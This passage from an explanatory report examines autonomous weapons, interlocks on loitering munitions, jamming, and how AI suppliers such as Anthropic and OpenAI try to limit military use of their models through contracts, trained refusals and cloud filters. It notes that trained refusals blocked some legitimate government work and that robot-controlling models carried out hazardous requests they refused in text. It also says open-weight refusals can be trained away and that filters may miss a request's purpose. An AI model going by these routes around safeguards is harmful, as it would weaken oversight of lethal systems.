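A record of what the operator saw is also useful after the strike. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies less in whether a person or a machine decides than in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from assumptions that nobody challenged. Investigators with a record of the picture, its date and the label could tell whether the operator misread good evidence or never had any.

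Planners of air strikes could apply the same idea to their files. If CNN's sources are right, staff could ignore the warnings about old intelligence in Minab. The system could have blocked approval until somebody had looked at a recent image. Commanders with thousands of old files would object to the delay, some with good reason. But in this case a recent image would probably have been enough, because according to Erfan's summary, a satellite picture from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings.

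### Must a person decide on every attack?

Human Rights Watch has campaigned for more than a decade against removing "meaningful human control" from decisions about force. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that armed forces are rapidly bringing AI into these decisions, from choosing targets to assessing likely civilian harm. *Reentering the Loop*, a Lieber Institute essay by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, reports that some states and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that the law of armed conflict already requires human input into lethal decisions.

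The best practical argument for this view is that a person may have information the software lacks. A Lieber Institute essay describes a Soviet officer whose computer reported incoming missiles and rated the data as highly reliable. He chose not to report the attack, and the warning turned out to be false. People were also better at identifying objects, at least until recently. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, against 84 per cent for human analysts, Air Force Times reports. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old for AI, and the gap may have closed since.

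Jensen and Sharp disagree, arguing that the law requires a competent and reasonable analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it. They would let autonomous weapons act alone once states had confirmed that the weapons could comply with the law, as long as commanders could still step in. On this view, people exercise their judgement when they design and test the weapon and decide where to send it.

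They also recognise that people will hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, and they want armed forces to encourage intervention where it is needed. But they would hold people responsible for unjustified interventions that make things worse. That could easily discourage necessary interventions too, because an operator who expects more trouble for wrongly stopping the machine than for wrongly trusting it will learn to trust it.

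The case for deciding in advance is strongest when the weapon defends against incoming missiles. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, and the crew must fire before it comes within 9 kilometres. That gives them 50 seconds. If eight missiles arrive together, a person who approves each shot separately has about six seconds for each, and a delay could kill everyone on board. An approval given in six seconds adds little judgement. The crew can exercise more judgement beforehand, when they decide whether to switch the system to automatic and which speeds and directions count as a threat.

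Those limits also suit this kind of control because radar can measure speed and direction, and very few harmless objects fly fast and low towards a warship. The assumption that such an object is hostile can be wrong, as the Patriot shootdowns showed, so crews still need to track friendly aircraft and be able to stop the system.

None of this transfers easily to a road used by both army lorries and ambulances. Speed and direction don't distinguish the two, and the commander can't know who will drive past in the next half-hour. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that military autonomy has a serious case behind it. It warns that armed forces may extend autonomous targeting from tightly limited air defence to ground combat and cities, using AI whose behaviour is hard to predict in conditions unlike its training.

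Exercising judgement in advance also changes who exercises it. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. Those developers may never see the road or read the commander's order. They can replace the operator's judgement only where they can predict what the weapon will encounter, and missiles over open water are far easier to predict than road traffic.

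It is therefore worth requiring an operator to approve each of the loitering munition's strikes while the radio works. The munition can usually wait 20 seconds, and the operator may spot an ambulance that the recogniser has missed. When the link fails, only the bounds still restrain the munition. A commander who lets it strike anyway relies on the recogniser and on having guessed correctly who would be on the road.

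## What do interlocks cost in battle, and can their owner remove them?

An army that requires an operator's approval before a loitering munition strikes gives up some lawful attacks whenever the link to the operator fails. Nuclear planners have faced a similar choice for more than 70 years, because their weapons must always work on a valid order and never without one. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Duke University scholar Peter Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that this "always/never" dilemma has no single best solution. War on the Rocks credits him with naming it.

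Measures that help with one half of the dilemma can make the other half worse. If lower ranks may fire on their own authority, an enemy can't paralyse the force by destroying its headquarters, but a confused officer may fire without an order. Locks and codes reduce that danger but add ways for a weapon to fail when the president has ordered its use. Feaver warns against designs that "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe", because an enemy who expected weapons to fail this way would have a reason to attack first.

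*Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes pre-delegation, the nuclear practice of authorising force in advance "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". A commander who lets a munition strike after it loses its link is also pre-delegating force, though with a much smaller weapon.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose the munition carries four locks: a safe-and-arm device, a timer, a position lock and an approval lock. If each independently blocks one lawful attack in 50 by mistake, all four will open in 0.98⁴, or 92 per cent, of lawful attacks. The army would need about 8 per cent more munitions to hit the same number of targets.

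That is a modest loss for a weapon that usually misses. *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets* (Safronov, 2026) reports that one Russian unit launched about 100 Lancet loitering munitions on one sector of the front and hit three targets. Lancets cost at least $30,000 each, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, so each hit cost at least $1 million. The report comes from a Ukrainian outlet and may describe an unusually bad unit, but at that hit rate the four locks would reduce the expected number of hits only from 3 to about 2.8.

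The approval lock can block far more lawful attacks than this, because it also needs a working link. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 vehicles are protected. Suppose the model mistakes 5 per cent of the others for protected ones, the link works 60 per cent of the time, and the operator catches two-thirds of the model's wrongful attacks and never refuses a lawful one.

| Rule for the munition | Lawful attacks | Wrongful attacks if the model's violation rate is 2.1% | Wrongful attacks if it is 38.6% |
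|---|---|---|---|
| Never needs approval | About 900 | 1.05 | 19.3 |
| Needs approval only while the link works | About 900 | 0.63 | 11.6 |
| Always needs approval | About 540 | 0.21 | 3.9 |

In this example, asking for approval while the link works prevents 40 per cent of wrongful attacks without blocking any lawful ones. Almost all of the lost lawful attacks result from forbidding attacks when the link is down. With the better model, the army gives up about 860 lawful attacks for each extra wrongful one it prevents, compared with 47 for the worse model. The case for a strict lock therefore depends heavily on the recogniser's error rate.

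Calculation alone can't determine how many missed lorries are worth sparing one ambulance. The table overstates the military loss, because a munition that can't strike now may regain its link and strike later, or the army can send another. Nuclear deterrence differs mainly because a failure to fire could be disastrous. Weapons that defend people against an incoming missile or drone are also an exception, since there may be no second chance to intercept it.

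Even a small error rate produces many errors over a war. Ukraine's defence minister counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). A lock that wrongly blocked one strike in 50 would have stopped about 16,000 of them. If one strike in 1,000 had hit something protected, there would have been about 820 wrongful attacks.

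### How forces in Ukraine deal with jamming

One response to jamming is to let the drone fly the last part of the attack by itself. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small Ukrainian drone that dozens of units already use. A pilot flew it by hand and selected an old car moving along a dirt road. When a red flash on his monitor showed that the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone followed the car. Its onboard computer can take over for the last 500 metres, which would take 20 seconds at 25 metres per second.

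AI-assisted navigation has a large military benefit. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) estimates that it raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Steckler repeats the estimate but adds that the strikes are still not very precise, and gives the price of the maker's guidance module as $300 per drone. The drone itself may cost about $400, which Chiu's *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (2026) reports as the price of one that destroyed a $19 million Russian helicopter. At the middle of each range, adding the module raises the price of a drone from about $400 to $700 but cuts the cost per drone that reaches its target from about $2,700 to $930.

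General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said in September that some drones in Ukraine keep driving towards their targets when their links are cut (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). This is a limited argument against human authorisation, because the maker told NPR that people select the targets. An article in a Norwegian engineering magazine also reports that pilots still fly the drones by hand until the last stretch, and says that full autonomy is hardly desirable militarily (Valle, 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*).

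An approval lock could work with this method if the operator gave approval at lock-on and it stayed valid for perhaps 30 seconds. Jamming during the final approach would then not stop the attack. But the operator could not call it off if someone walked up to the car. The method also would not help if jamming began well before the drone had found its target.

Another response is to replace the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries the picture back to the operator and commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share in April at 32 per cent for Ukraine as a whole and 24 per cent for Russia.

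Fibre-optic cables are good evidence that an army can keep a person in control under heavy jamming without accepting a less effective weapon. Steckler reports that a Ukrainian fibre-optic drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. But these drones are hard to make well. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes a soldier describing the risks his unit took to haul defective drones back and exchange them for working ones. A cable would also be a poor fit for the loitering munition, which has to circle for up to half an hour.

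Relay drones can extend the range of a radio link instead. They are now on the Ukrainian military's list of approved equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026). A relay requires another aircraft, which an enemy can also attack.

### Would a restrained weapon give the enemy a sanctuary?

If a munition loses permission to strike when it is jammed, an enemy has a reason to jam continuously and keep his lorries within the jammer's range. Burak Oktenli raises this objection to his own proposal in his Modern War Institute commentary. He answers that commanders should decide before the mission what a weapon may still do when its evidence is poor. It might track, return home, move to a better position or relay data. He would also let it attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while other kinds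 would need fresh confirmation from outside.

This only reduces the problem. A munition with no link can't report what it sees until it leaves the jammed area, and the lorries may have gone by then. If they are still there, the army can attack them with artillery or a cable-guided drone. A jammer that transmits constantly is also easier for the other side to find. But Oktenli notes that brief bursts of interference can be cheaper and harder to locate, which is why the rules for regaining permission matter.

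His distinction between kinds of target is the most useful part of the answer. A commander could choose the table's second rule for targets that nobody is likely to mistake for anything protected, such as a warship at sea, and the third for lorries on a road that ambulances use. To protect the ambulances, the commander would have to accept that the enemy still has a sanctuary on that road.

### Delay, weight and price

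A slow chain of command can prevent more attacks than an interlock. American pilots waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, according to Steckler. A lorry at 50 kilometres an hour crosses the munition's square in six minutes, and the munition's permitted time runs out after 30 minutes. Those delays came from rules of engagement and the number of people who had to agree, so a faster approval device would not have shortened them much.

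Safety reviews also delay new weapons. Ukraine has cut its testing and approval of uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and Euromaidan Press reports that it approves more than two new drone systems a day. In the United States, changing a proven fuze design alone might take 12 months. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his side doesn't worry about equipment that fails at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That is reasonable for a drone that won't fly, but it is a poor way to discover that a drone attacks ambulances, because the people harmed never agreed to the test. A standard module that reviewers check once and many makers then install, like the US Army's HEX, would avoid much of the delay.

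An interlock's price matters most for the cheapest drones. A $50 interlock, for example, would add 0.05 per cent to the price of an American Switchblade, which costs roughly $100,000, but 12.5 per cent to the price of a $400 drone. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026) says the country's industry can make more than 8 million small attack drones a year, so fitting them all would cost more than $400 million a year. More than 160 companies build these drones, and each would have to fit the device correctly. If the $50 interlock also wrongly blocked one attack in 50, the price and the blocked attacks together would raise the cost of each arrival for the drone with the guidance module from about $930 to $1,020.

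That 9 per cent increase is bearable, but weight may be a greater problem. On a small drone, an interlock's separate sensors and battery leave less weight for the main battery or the warhead. Steckler describes the same problem with navigation, where each extra sensor adds weight and increases the power and computing the drone needs.

The benefits also go to different people. An army gets extra hits from a guidance module, which justify its price. A safe-and-arm device protects the soldiers who handle the drone, so they have a good reason to want it. A position lock mostly protects civilians, who have no say in what an army buys. This may help explain why public accounts of the new American modules mention no limit on where a drone may strike.

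### Will rivals accept the same limits?

General Caine argues that the side that sees, understands, decides and acts first will have the advantage in future wars. On that view, any safeguard that takes time helps an opponent who does without it. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* makes a related complaint about "compliance-optimized" procurement, arguing that constraints have led adversaries to choices that make their weapons more lethal than Western procurement allows.

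Some limits put an army at a much greater disadvantage than others. It loses very little to a rival if its munitions can't explode beside their own crew, or if they become harmless after half an hour. It may lose a great deal if they need live human approval and the rival's don't. The argument against requiring live approval is probably strongest in air defence. Ukrainian interceptors destroyed a record 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press. That averages about 45 an hour across the whole country, but drones arrive in groups, so crews have less time for each decision than the average suggests.

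A rival's lack of restraint doesn't always give it an advantage. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia missed the propane tanks that were apparently its target. Soldiers also avoid weapons they don't trust. Steckler reports that an American warship captain delayed an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis because he was unsure about using it in combat. A limit that makes a weapon more predictable can therefore lead to wider use, though one captain's decision is weak evidence of how much wider.

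### Whom does an interlock restrain?

An interlock can stop an accident, an intruder who has taken over the software, or an AI model that ignores its instructions, because none of these can change the munition's wiring. But the owner has the tools, the time and usually the design drawings needed to rewire it.

Feaver told the senators that in nuclear command, hardware matters less than the rules for using it, and the rules matter less than the people who apply them. He also described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates a stronger incentive to find work-arounds, which the commanders may not know about. He warned that such work-arounds can undo radical hardware solutions. The Minuteman code panel that crews kept set to zeros is an example.

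An interlock is more likely to be removed the more lawful attacks it blocks. A timer that almost never blocks one will probably stay on the weapon. Soldiers who lose 360 lawful attacks out of 900 to an approval lock will want to get rid of it, and their commander may agree. Designers who want a safeguard to survive a long war may therefore do better with a weaker one that users can tolerate.

### Flight-zone limits on consumer drones

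The Chinese company DJI has provided a large public test of location limits on drones. It introduced its flight-zone system in 2013 as a voluntary safety feature, when there were few formal rules for drones. Fortune (2015) described a new version in which the drone compared its satellite position with a map and, by default, would not take off in or enter restricted areas. Users with verified accounts could unlock some of those areas themselves.

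DJI has since dropped the refusals. The change began in the UK and several EU countries in January 2024 and reached the United States on 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). The app now shows the former American no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on official maps, and warns the pilot but doesn't stop the flight (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*). The timing surprised some people because drones were then interfering with the response to the Los Angeles wildfires (PetaPixel, *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely*, 2025).

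DJI had fairly sensible reasons for the change. Regulators now publish their own maps and hold the operator responsible for a flight. Drones also broadcast an identification signal, which DJI's policy chief said lets the authorities enforce the rules. The announcement doesn't include a count of the flights that the old limits had stopped, so it is hard to judge how much the change reduced safety.

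The main lesson for weapons is that the limit was easy to remove. DJI had adopted it voluntarily and was free to withdraw it. Users only had to connect the app to the internet and accept an update, whereas a physical lock would have stayed on every drone already sold. DJI could also rely on the police to find a pilot who flew near an airport. Nobody can police an army that way in wartime, and inspection by other states would be much harder to arrange.

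### States, captors and groups that build their own

A state can remove almost any interlock from weapons it owns, so interlocks can't make it keep a promise it no longer wants to keep. Suppose it has 200,000 drones and a technician needs half an hour for each. The work would take 100,000 hours, so about 600 people could finish it in a month. The state could also order its next batch without interlocks.

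An interlock can still restrain people within the state that owns the weapon. A unit at the front may not have the tools or time to remove it, and a commander who wants the interlocks removed from a whole stockpile has to give an order that many people will see. Opened casings and missing parts are also evidence for a later investigation. President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American weapons as well as those in allied hands, which shows that a government may want to restrain its own forces.

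Captured weapons are different because the new owner starts without the codes or the drawings. Feaver says permissive action links were meant to leave a thief with an inert weapon. A code lock on the loitering munition could stop an enemy who captures one from launching it immediately. It gives much less protection over months, since a captor with a workshop can study the munition and build a copy, choosing to leave out the lock. According to Steckler, a small company reverse-engineered the American LUCAS attack drone from Iran's Shahed, and LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year after the company won a $30 million contract.

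An armed group that assembles its own drones has no interlock to remove. In Ukraine, a small attack drone and its guidance module together cost about $700, and no outside authority reviews what such a group builds. Even a rule that every arms factory obeyed would not affect the group. It still depends on others for processors and AI models, but controls on parts can be evaded. Russia, for example, obtains the American Nvidia processors found in some of its drones through grey-market suppliers.

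## Can the companies that supply the AI limit its use in weapons?

An army can remove an interlock from a drone it owns, and an armed group can build a drone without one. But a weapon that follows orders in ordinary language will probably need an AI model that a company has trained, and that company may set its own limits on how the model is used.

Suppose the loitering munition uses a commercial model to interpret the commander's order, and the model's maker objects to any attack that no operator has approved. The maker can ban such attacks in the contract or train the model to refuse. If it runs the model on servers that customers reach over a network, it can add filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. It can also keep the model on those servers so that no customer has a copy.

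| Supplier's means | On a drone with no connection | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Still binding, but the supplier can't see a breach | It can demand other terms, or break the ones it signed |
| Training the model to refuse | Works as well as it did before | Only with access to the model's parameters |
| Filters on a hosted service | Stop working | Not while the supplier runs them |
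| Keeping the model on servers | The drone can't use the model at all | Not without obtaining a copy |

Training is the only technical limit that stays with the model on a disconnected drone. It is hard to rely on, though, because models that refused hazardous requests in text often carried them out when they controlled a robot.

### The limits on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin described the limits on its use in unusual detail when she ruled on the company's dispute with the Pentagon in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

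The commercial version of Claude has filters that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a monitor that records risk scores and can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores. The company's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, but Lin found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's requests or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. To change anything, Anthropic had to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers would test before approving.

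Trained refusals had more practical effect. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling in the same dispute by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the case Lin describes, the national public health agency was using the commercial version, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Trained limits can therefore interfere with legitimate work, and the customer may need the supplier's help to remove them.

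### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and let the armed forces and their contractors use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

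Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He called partially autonomous weapons vital and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he said the leading AI systems of the day were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the guardrails such weapons needed did not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, considering it incompatible with democratic values even where the law did not yet prohibit it.

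On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose. He argued that the company wanted a veto over military operations, and that such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, warned in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans.

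If Michael's account is accurate, that telephone call is the Pentagon's best example, because a ship's crew with 50 seconds to stop a missile could not wait for a company to answer. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Judging by their public statements, neither side wanted such weapons at the time, but they disagreed about who would decide if that changed.

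The Pentagon has a good argument about authority, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that forces cannot plan properly if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. But a model can be unreliable at a task even when the use is lawful. The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate for software, and a model's maker may know more about its failures than the buyer does. The robot experiments support Amodei's doubts about general-purpose models, but he gave no acceptable error rate in his statement, so the Pentagon had no clear test to meet.

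### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here". The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

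On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, applying a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority considered motive irrelevant. The majority reasoned that Anthropic might be unable to access a deployed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not be expected to use models "trapped in amber". The majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

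The different laws explain much of the difference between the rulings, but the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought the Pentagon was punishing a critic, while the D.C. majority thought it had excluded a company for rejecting an essential contract term.

Under the majority's reasoning, the better a supplier's limit works, the more easily the Pentagon can treat it as a security risk. A limit trained into the model might stop an operation, which a written ban alone is unlikely to do. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the law as aimed at subversion and deception, and did not think it covered a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

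Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As far as is publicly known, the court had not decided by early December 2026. It had refused in April to suspend the designation during the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), so Claude remained excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

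### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic's stand. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that many AI researchers and policy experts criticised the decision. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": the company's technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions.

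The weapons ban in the contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower than the company's red line. The wording allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, except that they may not direct autonomous weapons on their own wherever a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve every attack, so an autonomous weapon that complied with the directive could fall outside the ban.

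OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting its rules. That would be important because the Pentagon is due to update its directive. However, the published sentence about human control of weapons gives no date, and only the other published sentence about weapons, which requires testing, cites a dated version of the directive.

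OpenAI relies more on its technical controls. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own filters, and involves security-cleared staff. It does not put the models on "edge devices", machines in the field such as drones. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that a weapon that decides for itself in battle needs its model on board, because it cannot use a model in a data centre without a connection. OpenAI therefore concludes that its cloud service could not power fully autonomous weapons.

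That is true of a munition with no radio link from launch to impact, but not of every munition. Suppose a loitering munition has a link for the first ten minutes. It sends pictures to a data centre, where a large model selects a lorry as the target and sends back the choice. The link then fails, and a single-purpose recognition model on board tracks the lorry until impact, much as Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance do. This is an autonomous weapon system because no operator has chosen or approved the target, even though the large model ran only in the data centre.

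Anthropic had made a similar objection. It rejected a cloud-only compromise during its negotiations with the Pentagon because the division between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient", according to Hvylya's *A Gradient, Not a Wall*, a Ukrainian outlet's summary of reporting in The Atlantic. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published, written just after OpenAI had won a deal that his own company had lost.

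In the munition example, OpenAI's filters would have to stop the attack, but they might not have enough information to do so. A request to find military vehicles in a picture looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or straight to a drone. A filter that has to infer the purpose of a request is another semantic safety constraint, and it lacks much of the context.

OpenAI still has far more control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, because it supplies them only through the cloud. It can watch for misuse, change its filters and cut off access. Anthropic had a stricter ban but no technical means to enforce it. OpenAI says other companies had reduced their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, which fits what Lin found about Claude Gov. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but after what happened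 to Anthropic, it would have to consider what the Pentagon might do in return.

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies, but others may not want them. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. Google's terms for its newest robot model rule out safety-critical uses, but these are general terms for developers and were not negotiated with a military.

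### Models that anyone can download

A supplier loses nearly all its control when it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The supplier may still attach terms, but it can't see who is running a copy or on what machine. It also can't filter requests or cut off access, because the copies don't run through its own service. A downloaded model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but anyone who has the parameters can weaken them with further training. An armed group that builds its own drones never signs a contract with the supplier, and a court order against the group would have little effect.

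The Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic also give it a reason to prefer open-weight models. No supplier can withdraw one, change it during an operation or require a phone call. Engineers can test a fixed copy for as long as they like, which helps safety as well as independence. They would get the maker's later improvements only by adopting a new version and testing it again.

OpenAI supplies some models only through the cloud and releases others as open source. Shoker, in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, cites Bloomberg's report that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms is using OpenAI models. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg on 12 February 2026 that the use of its open-source models in the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. OpenAI's main technical barrier to autonomous weapons is cloud-only supply, which does not cover open-source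 models because whoever downloads them can run them anywhere. The remaining limits on these models are the usage policy and any refusals that persist after users train them further.

### Spoken orders for groups of drones

The swarm trial involves the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. The Pentagon also launched a $100 million prize challenge in 2026 for "voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarming technology". SpaceX and Anthropic both reportedly pitched for it, according to Transformer. A pitch would not necessarily contradict Anthropic's opposition to fully autonomous weapons, since a person could direct a swarm by voice and still approve each attack.

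In the trial that Shoker describes, the AI turns speech into digital commands. Shoker, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that the company's policy can be read in more than one way. The AI could count as helping to build a weapon, or the language model could be judged separately from the weapon system around it.

Judging the translation separately is reasonable only if an error in it can't change what the swarm attacks. Suppose a commander says, "Two of you stay on that lorry, the rest come back." The model has to work out which lorry the commander means and whether "stay on" means follow or attack. If its output can include a command to strike, one wrong word can widen what several drones are allowed to do. If it can only move the drones and point their cameras, and each engagement has a separate lock, the same mistake probably wastes a few minutes.

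There appears to be no public information on which design the trial uses or who approves an attack in it. Knowing both would help more in judging the risk than knowing who supplied the model. It would also help settle how OpenAI's policy applies, because a tool that only moves cameras is much harder to call a weapon.

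## What do military rules and treaties require, and could compliance be checked?

A supplier's terms apply only to its own customers, but a state can make rules for every weapon its forces use, whoever built it, and a treaty can bind rival states as well. Someone still has to be able to check that forces comply, which is harder for a setting in a drone's software than for a missile in a silo.

### The Pentagon's directive

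The US military already has detailed rules in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive has four main requirements.

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- The weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and testers must examine it again after important changes.
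- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get new input from an operator before continuing.
- Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before it enters service.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the legal review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack don't need the senior review, which is reasonable given how little time their crews have to respond.

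For the loitering munition, the third demand rules out a strike after 30 minutes or outside the square. If the link is down, the munition can't get new input, so it has to abort the strike. A timer and a position lock could enforce this, but the directive leaves the mechanism to the designers, so a few lines of code would also comply.

The directive requires designers to minimise failures but does not specify a maximum rate, while the fuze standard gives exact rates. A munition can therefore have a numerical limit on the danger to its own crew but no such limit on the danger to an ambulance.

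The update due under June's presidential memorandum had apparently not appeared by the start of December 2026. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could reduce that freedom by putting the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, give operators a way to intervene or end an attack, and include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The weapons would also have to send their controllers adequate data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

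A strict reading of this would forbid the loitering munition from striking after its link fails, because nobody could then supervise or stop it. A looser reading would require only that an operator can supervise the munition while the link works. The committee probably meant something closer to the looser one, since it largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

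The draft would also create a register of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would at least give the Pentagon the kind of figures that were missing from the public record after the Patriot shootdowns.

The committee would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting. An AI system could therefore still help choose targets if a person made the decision to launch.

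The Senate Armed Services Committee says the provision would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, with standards for testing and human judgement. The Pentagon's operational test office would carry out those tests, but the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office may have too few people to apply the new standards.

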